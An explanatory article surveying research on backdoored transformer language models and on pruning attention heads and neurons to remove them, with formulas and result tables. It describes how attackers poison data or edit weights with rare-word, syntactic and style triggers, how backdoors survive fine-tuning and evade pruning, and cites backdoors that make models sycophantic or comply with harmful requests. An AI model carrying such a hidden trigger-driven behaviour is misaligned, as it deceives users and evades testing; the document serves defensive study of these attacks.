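# Pruning attention heads and feed-forward neurons to remove backdoors from transformer language models

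## Backdoors, attention heads, feed-forward neurons and pruning

A backdoor in a language model is a planted behaviour, called the payload, that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The model works normally on all other input, so ordinary testing gives users no reason for suspicion. Pruning is one proposed remedy, which switches off the parts of the network that the backdoor depends on and keeps the rest. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, those parts are attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and feed-forward neurons, which transform the information at each position separately. For pruning to be useful, the backdoor must depend on few enough parts to find and remove, and the model must be able to do without them.

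Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, built backdoored classifiers that label film reviews positive or negative. In one, the trigger was the nonsense word "cf" and the payload was the label "positive". The classifier gave a sentence about a "lifeless movie" a 0.10% probability of being positive. Inserting "cf" before "lifeless" raised the probability to 100%.

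An attacker can choose from more payloads when the model writes text. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models so that the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before a question made them agree with whatever answer the user had suggested, right or wrong. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, study models that comply with a harmful request when it comes with the trigger.

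### How an attacker plants a backdoor, and why it survives

The common method is to poison training data. The attacker inserts the trigger into some of the examples, changes their labels to the target class, and trains on these together with the clean examples. The training then minimises

E[L(f(x), y)] + E[L(f(x ⊕ t), y\*)]

where L is the usual classification loss, f the model, t the trigger, x ⊕ t the text with the trigger inserted, and y\* the target label. The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary text, and the second ties the trigger to the payload. Zhao, Xu and Yuan (2024), in *Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models*, put one of the words "cf", "bb", "ak" and "mn" into half of their training samples.

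An attacker can also change the weights directly. Kurita and colleagues replaced the embedding of "cf", the vector the model looks up for that token, with the average embedding of ten words strongly linked to positive reviews. The nonsense word therefore already resembled strong praise when the poisoned training began. Li and colleagues describe other attacks that skip training and edit the model's weights to store a trigger and its response.

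In the standard scenario, the attacker uploads a poisoned pre-trained model to a public site, and a user downloads it and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on private, clean data. The backdoor mostly survives. Fine-tuning adjusts weights in response to errors on the user's own examples, and the trigger "cf" almost never occurs in them, so its embedding gets a gradient close to zero and barely changes. After fine-tuning on SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews, the edited model of Kurita and colleagues still classified every negative sentence with a trigger as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary sentences was 92.3%, against 92.9% for an unpoisoned model.

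A backdoor can also survive fine-tuning when its trigger is common in the fine-tuning data. In the experiments in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021), a backdoor on "the" survived, while backdoors on "great" and "bad", which were also common, largely disappeared. The suggested reason is that training on sentiment changes how the model treats sentiment words but not how it treats "the". *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021) similarly reports that triggers survived better the less their embeddings resembled those of the words in the user's data. So a backdoor lasts when fine-tuning doesn't require the model to treat the trigger differently, and choosing a rare word is the easiest way to arrange that.

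A backdoor may not survive fine-tuning. When Kurita and colleagues raised the learning rate of the user's fine-tuning from 2e-5 to 5e-5, the share of negative sentences that the trigger flipped fell from 100% to 65%, and ordinary accuracy fell by about two points. Any pruning method therefore has to do better than fine-tuning at a higher learning rate.

### Inside one transformer layer

A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the design in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017).

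In the attention block, learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the output is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens: the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax turns each token's row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the token's output is the average of all the values under those weights. A token "attends to" another when the weight between them is large. The softmax is sharp: if a token's scores for four words are 0, 0, 0 and 5, the fourth word gets 98% of the weight. A head whose queries match the key of "cf" well enough will pass on the value of "cf" and almost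 nothing else.

A layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own smaller matrices. The common base version of BERT, the model in most of the classification trials, has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, write the output of the block as a plain sum with one term per head:

MHAtt(x) = Σₕ Attₕ(x)

The layer adds this sum to its input vector through a residual, or skip, connection. The running total from the first layer to the last is called the residual stream, a picture that comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Every head and every neuron adds a term to the stream. Pruning one deletes its term, and every later layer then computes on the altered total. BERT normalises the vector after each addition, so removing one term also rescales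 the others. Most recent generative models instead normalise the input to each block and leave the running total unnormalised.

The feed-forward block then acts on each position separately. In its plain form it is

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

In the original transformer, x has 512 entries and the hidden vector between the two matrices has 2,048. Each hidden entry is one neuron. Neuron j computes a number from x using column j of W₁. The block multiplies row j of W₂ by that number and adds the result to its output, so the neuron contributes nothing when the number is zero.

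Recent generative models mostly use a gated form, one of several that *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced:

FFN(x) = (σ(xW_gate) ⊙ xW_up)W_down

Here σ is a smooth activation function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A neuron's activation is now the product of two numbers, one from the gate matrix and one from the "up" matrix, and row j of the "down" matrix holds what neuron j adds to the stream. PaLM, Llama and Qwen all use a gated block, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

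Feed-forward neurons work within a single position, so only attention can carry information about the trigger word "cf" from its position to the one where the model produces its answer. A backdoor with a trigger word elsewhere in the text must therefore use at least one head, but it may use dozens, in several layers, along routes that can substitute for each other. Neurons can still matter before or after this transfer, by recognising the trigger or by turning its presence into the payload.

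### What pruning sets to zero

To prune a head, Michel and colleagues multiply each term of the sum above by a factor ξₕ and set that factor to 0 for the chosen head. Setting all the head's attention weights to zero has the same effect, since the head's output is a sum of values multiplied by those weights. The skip connection still passes the block's input vector along unchanged.

In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) set to zero both the head's output and the skip-connection values that the layer adds to it. Zhao and colleagues do the same. Lyu and colleagues describe this as more aggressive than earlier head pruning. It removes part of what earlier layers computed as well as the head's own contribution, so a resulting change in the model's behaviour may not be due to the head alone.

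Zeroing a neuron's row in W₂, or in the down matrix of a gated block, is enough to prune it. In a gated block with the usual activation function, SiLU, zeroing the neuron's column in either of the other two matrices also works, because SiLU(0) = 0 and the product is therefore zero in both cases. Li and colleagues use a softer variant, damping, which multiplies the chosen weights by a factor between 0 (full pruning) and 1.

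Transformers tolerate a fair amount of pruning. Michel and colleagues took a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another and removed its attention heads, starting with those least important to the task. They could remove up to 40% of the heads without a noticeable loss in performance, but performance fell sharply after that. Their model had no backdoor, and the heads that can be removed without harming the task may not be the ones a backdoor uses.

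### Encoders and decoders

BERT is an encoder in which each token can attend to the words on both its left and its right in every layer (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). The model puts a special token, [CLS], before the text, and a small classifier predicts the label from that token's final vector. In the running example, the backdoor succeeds if enough information from "cf" reaches [CLS]. Lyu and colleagues found heads in backdoored BERTs whose attention jumps to the trigger when it appears.

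Llama, Qwen and other generative models are decoder-only. Each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, because the model sets the scores for later ones to minus infinity before the softmax. These models have no [CLS] token. They generate text by predicting the next token from the vector at the last position, appending it to the text and repeating. The backdoor's payload is then a whole reply, and the trigger can influence every step of it. A head-pruning rule based on the attention of [CLS] has no direct equivalent in these models, which is one reason why results on BERT do not simply carry over.

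### Measuring a backdoor

Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. For text classifiers most trials report it as the label flip rate (LFR): insert the trigger into every test example outside the target class, and count how many the model puts in the target class. In the running example,

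LFR = (negative reviews with "cf" that the model calls positive) / (all negative reviews with "cf")

Suppose the test set has 500 positive and 500 negative reviews. The backdoored classifier labels 920 of the 1,000 correctly, a clean accuracy of 92%. With the trigger "cf" inserted into the 500 negative reviews, it labels 490 of them positive, a label flip rate (LFR) of 98%. After pruning, it labels 60 of them positive, an LFR of 12%, and labels 910 of the original 1,000 correctly, a clean accuracy of 91%. A classifier without any backdoor might mislabel 40 of the same 500 reviews, an LFR of 8%, so not all 60 errors are necessarily due to the backdoor, and no defence can be expected to reduce the LFR much below 8%.

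Clean accuracy is a very weak indicator of whether a model has a backdoor. On Amazon reviews, the backdoored models of Lyu and colleagues had an average accuracy of 95.12% and the clean ones 95.13%, while the attack succeeded every time.

Measuring ASR for a generative model requires deciding which replies count as successes. Li and colleagues use another language model to judge whether the reply actually answers the harmful request. Khilar counts replies that follow the user's wrong suggestion. ASR figures from such different set-ups are not comparable with each other or with an LFR.

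### Three kinds of trigger

The classification trials use rare words, sentence structure and style as triggers. Rare words such as "cf" are the simplest. Several attacks use them but differ in how firmly they embed the backdoor in the weights.

The syntactic attack, HiddenKiller, uses a paraphrasing program to rewrite the sentence to fit an unusual template. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) gives this template as S(SBAR)(,)(NP)(VP)(.), which means a subordinate clause, a comma, a subject, a predicate and a full stop. "The film is dull" might become "When you watch it, the film is dull." The style attack, StyleBkd, uses another program to rewrite the text in the style of the Bible or of poetry. Both attacks spread the trigger over the sentence, so there is no single token for an attention head to attend to.

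These rewritings also disturb the measurement. Zhao and colleagues tested a BERT model that nobody had poisoned, and poisoned ones after ordinary fine-tuning without any defence, all on SST-2:

| Trigger | LFR, clean model | LFR, backdoored model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rare word (plain data poisoning) | 8.3% | 100.0% |
| Syntax (HiddenKiller) | 25.5% | 41.7% |
| Style (StyleBkd, Bible) | 17.8% | 35.4% |

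The clean model makes more mistakes on rewritten sentences, probably because rewriting loses some of their meaning. A defence can therefore lower LFR by up to about 92 points against the rare-word attack, but only by 16 to 18 points against the other two. For those two, an LFR of 30% may be close to the best available result, even though it looks like failure.

### What the defender has to work with

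The defender usually has the suspect model's weights and some clean data for the task. Zhao and colleagues assume that the defender doesn't know the trigger, the target class or how the attacker trained the model, and has no copy of the model that is known to be safe. Li and colleagues make similar assumptions for generative models, and their method must search for a working trigger before pruning.

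Other methods use more information. Khilar compares the suspect model with the trusted base model that the attacker fine-tuned. Lyu and colleagues used the real triggers to choose which heads to prune, and presented this as an analysis of the backdoor, not as a defence.

A defender who doesn't have the trigger cannot measure the LFR. They can judge how far the pruning has gone only by clean accuracy, and they must choose which heads or neurons to prune by how those behave on clean text. The earliest such rule, from work on image classifiers, was to prune the neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs.

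## How neuron pruning was carried over from image classifiers

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, proposed defending image and speech classifiers against backdoors by pruning dormant neurons. They reasoned that a network which learns a backdoor without losing accuracy must have spare capacity, so the backdoor probably sits in neurons that are inactive on ordinary inputs. In their face-recognition network, where the trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses, some neurons in the last convolutional layer were inactive on ordinary faces but became active when the sunglasses appeared.

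### Fine-Pruning on convolutional networks

The defender runs clean inputs through the suspect network and records each neuron's average activation. They then remove neurons, starting with those with the lowest average activation, and measure accuracy on clean inputs after each removal. Once accuracy has dropped by more than a chosen amount, they stop and fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

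Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer of three networks. Removing the least active neurons changed nothing, because neither clean inputs nor the trigger activated them. Further pruning removed neurons that only the trigger activated. The attack success rate (ASR) fell sharply once 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed, while clean accuracy held. Clean accuracy fell only when pruning reached neurons that clean inputs activated. With the loss of clean accuracy limited to about 4 percentage points, pruning alone cut ASR from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for spoken digits and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

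An attacker who expects pruning can get round it. Liu and colleagues built a version of the attack that confines the backdoor to neurons that clean inputs also activate, and leaves the dormant ones as decoys. On the face network, pruning weakened this backdoor only after accuracy had fallen below 23%. Fine-tuning works better here because clean data activates the neurons that carry the backdoor, so training can change them. It works less well on an ordinary backdoor because the networks use the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for any negative input. A neuron that outputs zero on every clean input gets a gradient of zero, so fine-tuning doesn't change its weights.

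Pruning a network before fine-tuning it can weaken a backdoor more than fine-tuning alone. On the ordinary speech backdoor, fine-tuning alone left an attack success rate of 44%, while pruning followed by fine-tuning left 2%. For traffic signs, the figures were 92% and 29%. For faces, fine-tuning alone was enough. Liu and colleagues tested only convolutional networks with ReLU activations, and they wrote that they could not be sure the defence applies to all deep networks.

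### Pruning by sensitivity

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, choose neurons by how easily a small change to them disturbs the network. They multiply each neuron's weights w and bias b by factors close to 1, and pick the factors that increase the loss L on clean images the most:

max L((1 + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b), with every δ and ξ between −ε and ε

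Under the same limit ε, backdoored networks made more errors than clean ones, and most of the errors went to the attacker's target class even though no image contained the trigger. Wu and Wang's explanation is that slightly larger weights and biases can wake a dormant backdoor neuron. Their method learns a mask m with one number between 0 and 1 for each neuron, by minimising

α L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) max L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b)

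The α term keeps the masked network accurate, and the other term makes it stable under the worst perturbation. The defender then prunes every neuron whose final mask value is below a threshold, and does no fine-tuning.

Wu and Wang compared the two methods on ResNet-18, an image network, using 500 clean images and six attacks. On average, Adversarial Neuron Pruning lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 96 points and accuracy by 1.5 points. Fine-Pruning lowered ASR by 76 points and accuracy by 2.0 points, and it left an ASR of 65% against an attack that blends the trigger into the picture. So the dormancy rule can fail even on image networks, for which it was designed.

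### What changes in a transformer

Liu and colleagues call a neuron dormant when its output is exactly zero. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a low average means the neuron rarely fires. BERT instead uses the activation function GELU(x) = xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. GELU is slightly negative for every negative x, with a minimum of about −0.17. SiLU, the usual choice in gated blocks, has a similar shape and a minimum of about −0.28. *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), which studies backdoors that capture a user's training data, points out that a backdoor built on GELU can never shut down fully.

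Ranking neurons by average activation can therefore select the wrong ones to prune. Suppose that on clean text neuron A always outputs −0.15, neuron B outputs 0.1 on half the tokens and −0.1 on the rest, and neuron C always outputs 0. Their averages are −0.15, 0 and 0, so the original rule prunes A first and ties B with C, although only C is dormant. Averaging the absolute values gives 0.15, 0.1 and 0, so C is pruned first. The problem is worse in a gated block, where large activations can be positive or negative.

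A neuron's absolute activation doesn't fully determine its importance, because a small activation can matter more than a large one if the neuron's row in the output matrix is larger. The defender must also decide which tokens to average over, because a neuron may be inactive on most words and still be essential at the [CLS] position.

An attention head produces one vector per token, so its output for a whole text is a matrix rather than a single activation that can be ranked. It also has no natural "off" state, because it always outputs an average of value vectors and contributes almost nothing only when that average is close to zero. To rank heads, a defender has to reduce each matrix to a number, such as its average size or the head's effect on the loss, or use the attention weights instead.

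The residual stream creates another difficulty. In AlexNet, which Liu and colleagues used for speech, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, so removing a channel from the last convolutional layer removes everything that channel carried. In a transformer, if a head in layer 4 has already copied information about the trigger "cf" into the [CLS] vector, pruning neurons in layer 12 doesn't remove that information. But skip connections alone don't defeat pruning, since Wu and Wang got ASR below 4% on ResNet-18, which also has them.

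*DF-LoGiT* (2026) describes a backdoor in vision transformers, which process image patches as tokens. The backdoor stores a record of the trigger in a reserved entry of the [CLS] vector, and a late layer acts on that record. The neurons involved are also active on clean images. Fine-Pruning removed only 644 hidden neurons, 3.49% of the total, before reaching its accuracy limit with a drop of 4.5 points, and the backdoor mechanism was still intact. Liu and colleagues could remove far more, 68% to 82%, although they pruned a single layer and worked on easier tasks. Ranking neurons by signed averages would also explain some of the difference, since it removes neurons with steady negative outputs early.

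Finally, the stopping rule depends on clean accuracy, but generated text has no single correct label to check against. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) instead uses the model's score on image captions or on questions about images. It applies Fine-Pruning to the model's backdoored adapter module, tries pruning ratios from 10% to 95%, and chooses the largest one that keeps the score within 2.5% of its starting value, so the rule protects only the abilities that the score measures.

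Adversarial Neuron Pruning needs a loss but not necessarily class labels, so next-token prediction loss could replace the classification loss. The larger number of neurons in transformers is a bigger worry, because Wu and Wang attribute the method's modest need for data to its small number of masks, 4,810 for ResNet-18. BERT-base has 36,864 hidden feed-forward neurons, and Llama-2-7B has about 352,000.

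### Conflicting results on BERT

The best result for Fine-Pruning on a language model comes from *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*. During pre-training, the paper's attack ties each of six rare symbols, such as "⊗", to a preset output vector, regardless of the surrounding text. After the user fine-tunes BERT on their own task, each symbol pushes the classifier towards some label. To defend the fine-tuned model, the researchers measured activations in the attention and feed-forward blocks, pruned the dormant outputs and fine-tuned again.

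| Task and target label | ASR before | ASR after | Clean score before | Clean score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews: positive | 100.0% | 8.7% | 93.2 | 92.0 |
| Film reviews: negative | 93.0% | 12.5% | 93.2 | 92.0 |
| Toxic language: toxic | 99.9% | 9.3% | 80.7 | 80.0 |
| Toxic language: not toxic | 91.9% | 44.6% | 80.7 | 80.0 |
| Spam: spam | 99.2% | 2.1% | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| Spam: not spam | 92.5% | 2.0% | 98.7 | 98.6 |

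The clean score is accuracy for film reviews. For the other tasks it is macro F1, an average that weights both classes equally. Much of the 44.6% may be ordinary error rather than failure, since an attack that only searches for awkward inputs and never alters the model already made 30.4% of the toxic texts pass as harmless.

The researchers tried pruning ratios from 10% to 60% on each dataset and kept the one that best resisted the attack while preserving normal performance. A real defender could not choose the ratio this way, because measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger. The researchers also pruned output neurons, which are entries of the vector that a block adds to the residual stream, rather than the hidden neurons inside the feed-forward block. Zeroing one of these entries stops that block from changing the corresponding entry of the residual stream, but other blocks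 can still change it.

*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* reports the opposite outcome for a very similar attack, which also ties triggers to preset output vectors. The researchers pruned BERT's hidden neurons, ranked by their activation after GELU on clean text. They measured a trigger's strength by how many copies of it a text needs before the label flips. For most triggers, this number did not change until 30% of the neurons had been pruned, and by then clean accuracy had dropped from 98.35% to 89.45%. At 50%, accuracy was down to 65% and two triggers, "serendipity" and "Descartes", still worked.

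Since the attacks are so similar, the results probably differ because the two groups carried out the defence differently. The trial with the poor result describes only gradual neuron removal, so its accuracy figures may not include any recovery from fine-tuning. It also pruned different units from the other trial. Neither trial tested the effects of these differences separately.

The name "Fine-pruning" has also been used for a method that prunes weights rather than neurons. *Fine-mixing* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tests a version that sets individual weights to zero based on their size, then retrains those weights on 64 clean examples. It reports that ASR remained at 100% on film reviews and averaged 99.7% on Amazon reviews. This result is a reason for caution about small clean datasets, but it provides little evidence about dormant neurons.

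### A transformer for tables

*Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) followed the original procedure more closely and reported pruning and fine-tuning separately. Its model, FT-Transformer, turns each column of a table into a token. The task was to predict the type of forest on a piece of land, and the trigger was an altered value in a single column.

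They pruned the output neurons of the feed-forward blocks, quietest first, until the backdoor was gone, and then fine-tuned on 20,000 clean rows:

| Stage | Clean accuracy | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the defence | 95.4% | 99.7% |
| After pruning | 70.2% | 1.7% |
| After fine-tuning | 92.1% | 4.2% |

Half the neurons had to be pruned to remove the backdoor, which lowered accuracy by 25 points. Fine-tuning then recovered 22 of those points. Accuracy declined from the start, while the attack success rate began to fall only after about 20% of the neurons had been removed. Pruning was attractive for convolutional networks because there was a range in which the attack success rate collapsed while accuracy held, but no such range appeared here.

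Pleiter and colleagues conclude from the curve that the model has no neurons that serve only the backdoor. They did not compare individual neurons on inputs with and without the trigger, and a poor ranking of neurons could produce a similar curve even if some did serve only the backdoor. The curve resembles the one Liu and colleagues got from their pruning-aware attack, although here the attacker had not tried to evade pruning.

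Pleiter and colleagues did not prune the attention layers because the trigger sits in one column, so the model needs no context from other columns to detect it. When they also pruned attention layers, removing the backdoor reduced accuracy by twice as much. They took this as confirmation that attention contributes little to the backdoor, but it is better evidence that pruning attention outputs harms accuracy. Attention must still carry the effect of the altered column to the position where the model makes its prediction.

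This trial, too, relied on information that a defender lacks, because Pleiter and colleagues used the attack success rate (ASR) to decide when to stop pruning. A defender who followed the original rule and stopped once accuracy had dropped 4 points would have quit long before it fell to 70%, probably leaving most of the backdoor intact.

### Fine-Pruning with a fixed accuracy limit

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, ran Fine-Pruning as a baseline on BERT and Llama-2-7B. They used a stopping rule that a defender could follow, ending the pruning once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. The models classified film reviews by sentiment and news articles by topic. The triggers included rare words, syntax, exclamatory sentences (Cbat), substituted synonyms (NWS) and rewriting by ChatGPT (BGMAttack).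 The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after the defence.

| Attack | BERT, sentiment | BERT, topic | Llama-2-7B, sentiment | Llama-2-7B, topic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets (rare word) | 99.7 → 26.4% | 99.1 → 21.2% | 88.7 → 46.4% | 82.3 → 41.1% |
| HiddenKiller (syntax) | 94.2 → 36.5% | 95.0 → 29.0% | 83.3 → 48.3% | 81.3 → 43.5% |
| Cbat | 95.4 → 39.2% | 94.2 → 34.0% | 85.3 → 50.1% | 78.4 → 58.1% |
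| NWS | 90.2 → 25.3% | 92.8 → 25.7% | 89.3 → 32.0% | 75.7 → 44.2% |
| BGMAttack | 91.3 → 37.2% | 97.2 → 23.7% | 84.2 → 39.3% | 80.2 → 47.2% |

Fine-Pruning left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 30% on BERT and 45% on Llama-2-7B. Some of this came from the backdoor rather than from ordinary errors on altered text, because Jin and colleagues' own method, which adjusts suspicious attention heads to resemble safe ones, reached a lower ASR in all 20 cases. For example, on the syntax attack against BERT's sentiment classifier, their method left an ASR of 15.7% and Fine-Pruning left 36.5%, so at least 20 points of Fine-Pruning's ASR came from the backdoor.

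Fine-Pruning still mostly outperformed fine-tuning alone, which Jin and colleagues also tested. On BERT, fine-tuning alone left an ASR of 38% to 67%, higher than with Fine-Pruning for every attack. On Llama-2-7B, Fine-Pruning did better in seven cases out of ten. The comparison somewhat favors Fine-Pruning, because their form of fine-tuning deliberately changes suspicious heads only slowly.

It is unclear why the larger model did worse. Jin and colleagues say they removed neurons that "remain inactive on clean inputs", but they don't say what counts as inactive when the activation function is GELU or SiLU, or which layers they pruned. Pruning also lowered accuracy more on Llama-2-7B than on BERT. The drop was at most 3.3 points on BERT, but on Llama-2-7B it was more than 4 points in three cases and 5.8 in the worst.

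### Code completion

*You Autocomplete Me* (2020) was an early test of Fine-Pruning on a generative model. The attack made a GPT-2 code-completion model suggest insecure options, such as a weak encryption mode. The defence removed the 80% of units in the last layer's representation with the smallest activations, then fine-tuned the model on clean code. Pruning at this point avoids the problem of the residual stream, because everything the model has computed must pass through the final vector.

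The defence worked if only the model's top suggestion counts. In one attack through poisoned training data, the insecure encryption mode went from being the top suggestion 100% of the time to 0%, but it was still among the top five 93.6% of the time. This would hardly matter for a classifier, but a code editor shows several suggestions, and a text generator that samples its output can pick one that is not ranked first. The defence also lowered GPT-2's score on a benchmark of correct completions by up to 2.3 points, about three times the average drop from the attacks that poisoned the model directly.

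*Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) pruned far less. The researchers recorded activations on 20,000 clean samples, removed the least active 4% or 8% of neurons and fine-tuned on 3 GB of clean code. They judged the defence viable and found the model as useful as before pruning, or slightly more so. But removing 8% instead of 4% further reduced the share of insecure completions in only one of the attacks, which suggests that the fine-tuning may account for most of the reduction. A user who has that much clean code and can train on it also has less need for someone else's model.

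## What attention heads do when a trigger appears

Attention heads have no dormant state, but a backdoor may change which tokens they attend to. Lyu and colleagues compared clean and backdoored BERT classifiers and found that in most of the backdoored ones, some heads shift their attention from their usual token to the trigger when it appears. They named this attention focus drifting, and later work on pruning heads builds on it. Their analysis used the real triggers, which a defender would not have.

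### The models and the definition

Lyu and colleagues trained 1,375 models to label reviews positive or negative, 686 with a backdoor and 689 without. They trained 900 on IMDB film reviews, 200 on SST-2, 200 on Yelp and 75 on Amazon. The trigger was a single character, a neutral word such as "entirely", or a phrase of two or three words. The attacks succeeded on 97% to 100% of triggered inputs.

To describe where a head's attention goes, they found the token to which each token in the text gives its largest weight. Token t is the head's focus if more than a share α of the n tokens give their largest weight to t:

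(1/n) Σᵢ 1[argmaxⱼ Aᵢⱼ = t] > α

Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j, and 1[...] equals 1 when the bracketed condition holds and 0 otherwise. The head counts as an attention focus head if this happens in more than β sentences of a development set.

A semantic head focuses on a strongly positive or negative word, such as "brilliant". A separator head focuses on [CLS], a comma, a full stop or [SEP], the token that marks the end of a text. A non-semantic head focuses on any other token. A head drifts if adding the trigger to the text moves its focus to the trigger.

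For IMDB, Yelp and Amazon, α was 0.6 for semantic and separator heads and 0.5 for non-semantic heads. For SST-2, α was 0.3 for all head types because the texts average only nine words. β was 36 sentences for separator heads and 5 for the others. The paper describes a development set of 80 sentences, so a few sentences are enough for a head to qualify as semantic.

In a ten-token review with α = 0.6, "brilliant" is a head's focus if at least seven tokens give it their largest weight. Inserting the trigger "entirely" makes eleven tokens, and the head has drifted if at least seven of them give their largest weight to "entirely". The definition ignores how large those weights are, so a weight of 0.15 would count if all the token's other weights were smaller. In practice, the weights on the trigger were much larger. On IMDB, their average in drifting heads was 0.52 for semantic heads, 0.67 for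 separator heads and 0.39 for non-semantic heads.

### How often heads drift

The table gives the percentage of backdoored and clean models in which at least one head of each type drifted.

| Dataset | Semantic heads, backdoored / clean | Separator heads, backdoored / clean | Non-semantic heads, backdoored / clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB | 79 / 10 | 86 / 1 | 81 / 18 |
| SST-2 | 74 / 16 | 80 / 1 | 81 / 28 |
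| Yelp | 82 / 5 | 93 / 1 | 89 / 12 |
| Amazon | 81 / 8 | 89 / 0 | 91 / 28 |

Drift in separator heads best distinguishes backdoored models from clean ones. Semantic and non-semantic heads also drift in a fair number of clean models, so an inserted word can attract attention without a backdoor. Between 7% and 20% of the backdoored models had no drifting separator head, even though the attacks almost always worked.

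Lyu and colleagues report that the contrast holds over a fairly wide range of α and β. For semantic heads, however, its size depends a lot on how often attention must move to the trigger for a model to count. *Analyzing Multi-Head Attention on Trojan BERT Models*, a course project by Wang (2024), examined 95 backdoored and 94 clean models trained on IMDB. Among models with semantic heads, attention moved to the trigger in 90% of the backdoored ones and 51% of the clean ones. For heads that focus on separators and similar tokens, the figures were 94% and 2%. The clean models with redirected semantic heads showed the effect in only 31% of sentences on average, compared with 91% for the backdoored models, so requiring it in a larger share of sentences would exclude many of those clean models.

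On average, 14 of the 47 separator heads in a backdoored IMDB model drifted, as did 5 of the 7 semantic heads and 7 of the 10 non-semantic heads. Separator heads occurred in every layer, but only those in the last few layers drifted. Semantic and non-semantic heads were mostly in the last three layers.

That makes about 26 drifting heads per model, assuming no head is counted under more than one type. Their share of all heads is uncertain because the paper lists 8 heads per layer (96 in total) for its BERT model, but bert-base-uncased, the public model it names, has 12 per layer (144 in total). The share is 27% by the first count and 18% by the second.

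### How much attention the trigger gets

In *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) directly measured how much attention each token receives by averaging the weights it gets from all tokens in the text. Lyu's doctoral thesis, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2025), repeats these measurements and restates the drifting study with the same figures.

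| Tokens receiving attention | All heads, clean model | All heads, backdoored model | Top 1% of heads, clean model | Top 1% of heads, backdoored model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | 0.042 | 0.125 | 0.210 | 0.890 |
| Other tokens beside the trigger | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| Tokens in clean text | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.071 | 0.071 |

Averaged over all heads, the trigger gets about three times as much attention in a backdoored model as in a clean one. Heads in the backdoored model vary widely, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.172. In the top 1% of heads, about one per model, the trigger gets nearly all the attention (0.890), compared with 0.210 in the clean model's top 1%. Comparing top heads in both models is fairer than using the clean model's average, because selecting the heads with the highest values would give a high figure in any model.

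The top 1% is a much smaller group than the 26 or so drifting heads. The ranking only finds where attention to the trigger is most extreme, so the group's small size doesn't mean that the backdoor depends on one head.

On clean text, the backdoored model's figures are nearly the same as the clean model's. Lyu also compared how evenly heads spread their attention on clean text and found no reliable difference between clean and backdoored models. A defender without the trigger therefore cannot find these heads by looking for unusually concentrated attention.

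### Removing the drifting heads

Lyu and colleagues tested whether drifting heads cause the wrong answers by pruning them and measuring accuracy on triggered inputs. They used pruning only to diagnose the backdoor and left a defence to future work. The table gives the accuracy gain, in percentage points, from pruning the drifting heads of each type.

| Dataset | Semantic | Separator | Non-semantic | All three types |
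| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB | 2.17 | 22.29 | 6.04 | 30.81 |
| SST-2 | 0.10 | 15.00 | 1.82 | 23.15 |
| Yelp | 2.13 | 21.60 | 6.95 | 32.02 |
| Amazon | 2.78 | 16.53 | 8.06 | 21.67 |

Before pruning, the attack succeeded on 96.8% of triggered IMDB reviews, leaving accuracy on them at about 3%. Removing all drifting heads raised that accuracy to about 34%. On Amazon, it rose from 0% to about 22%. Random guessing between two labels would have given 50%. The backdoor still worked on roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of triggered inputs, even though the researchers knew the trigger and removed every head that met their definition.

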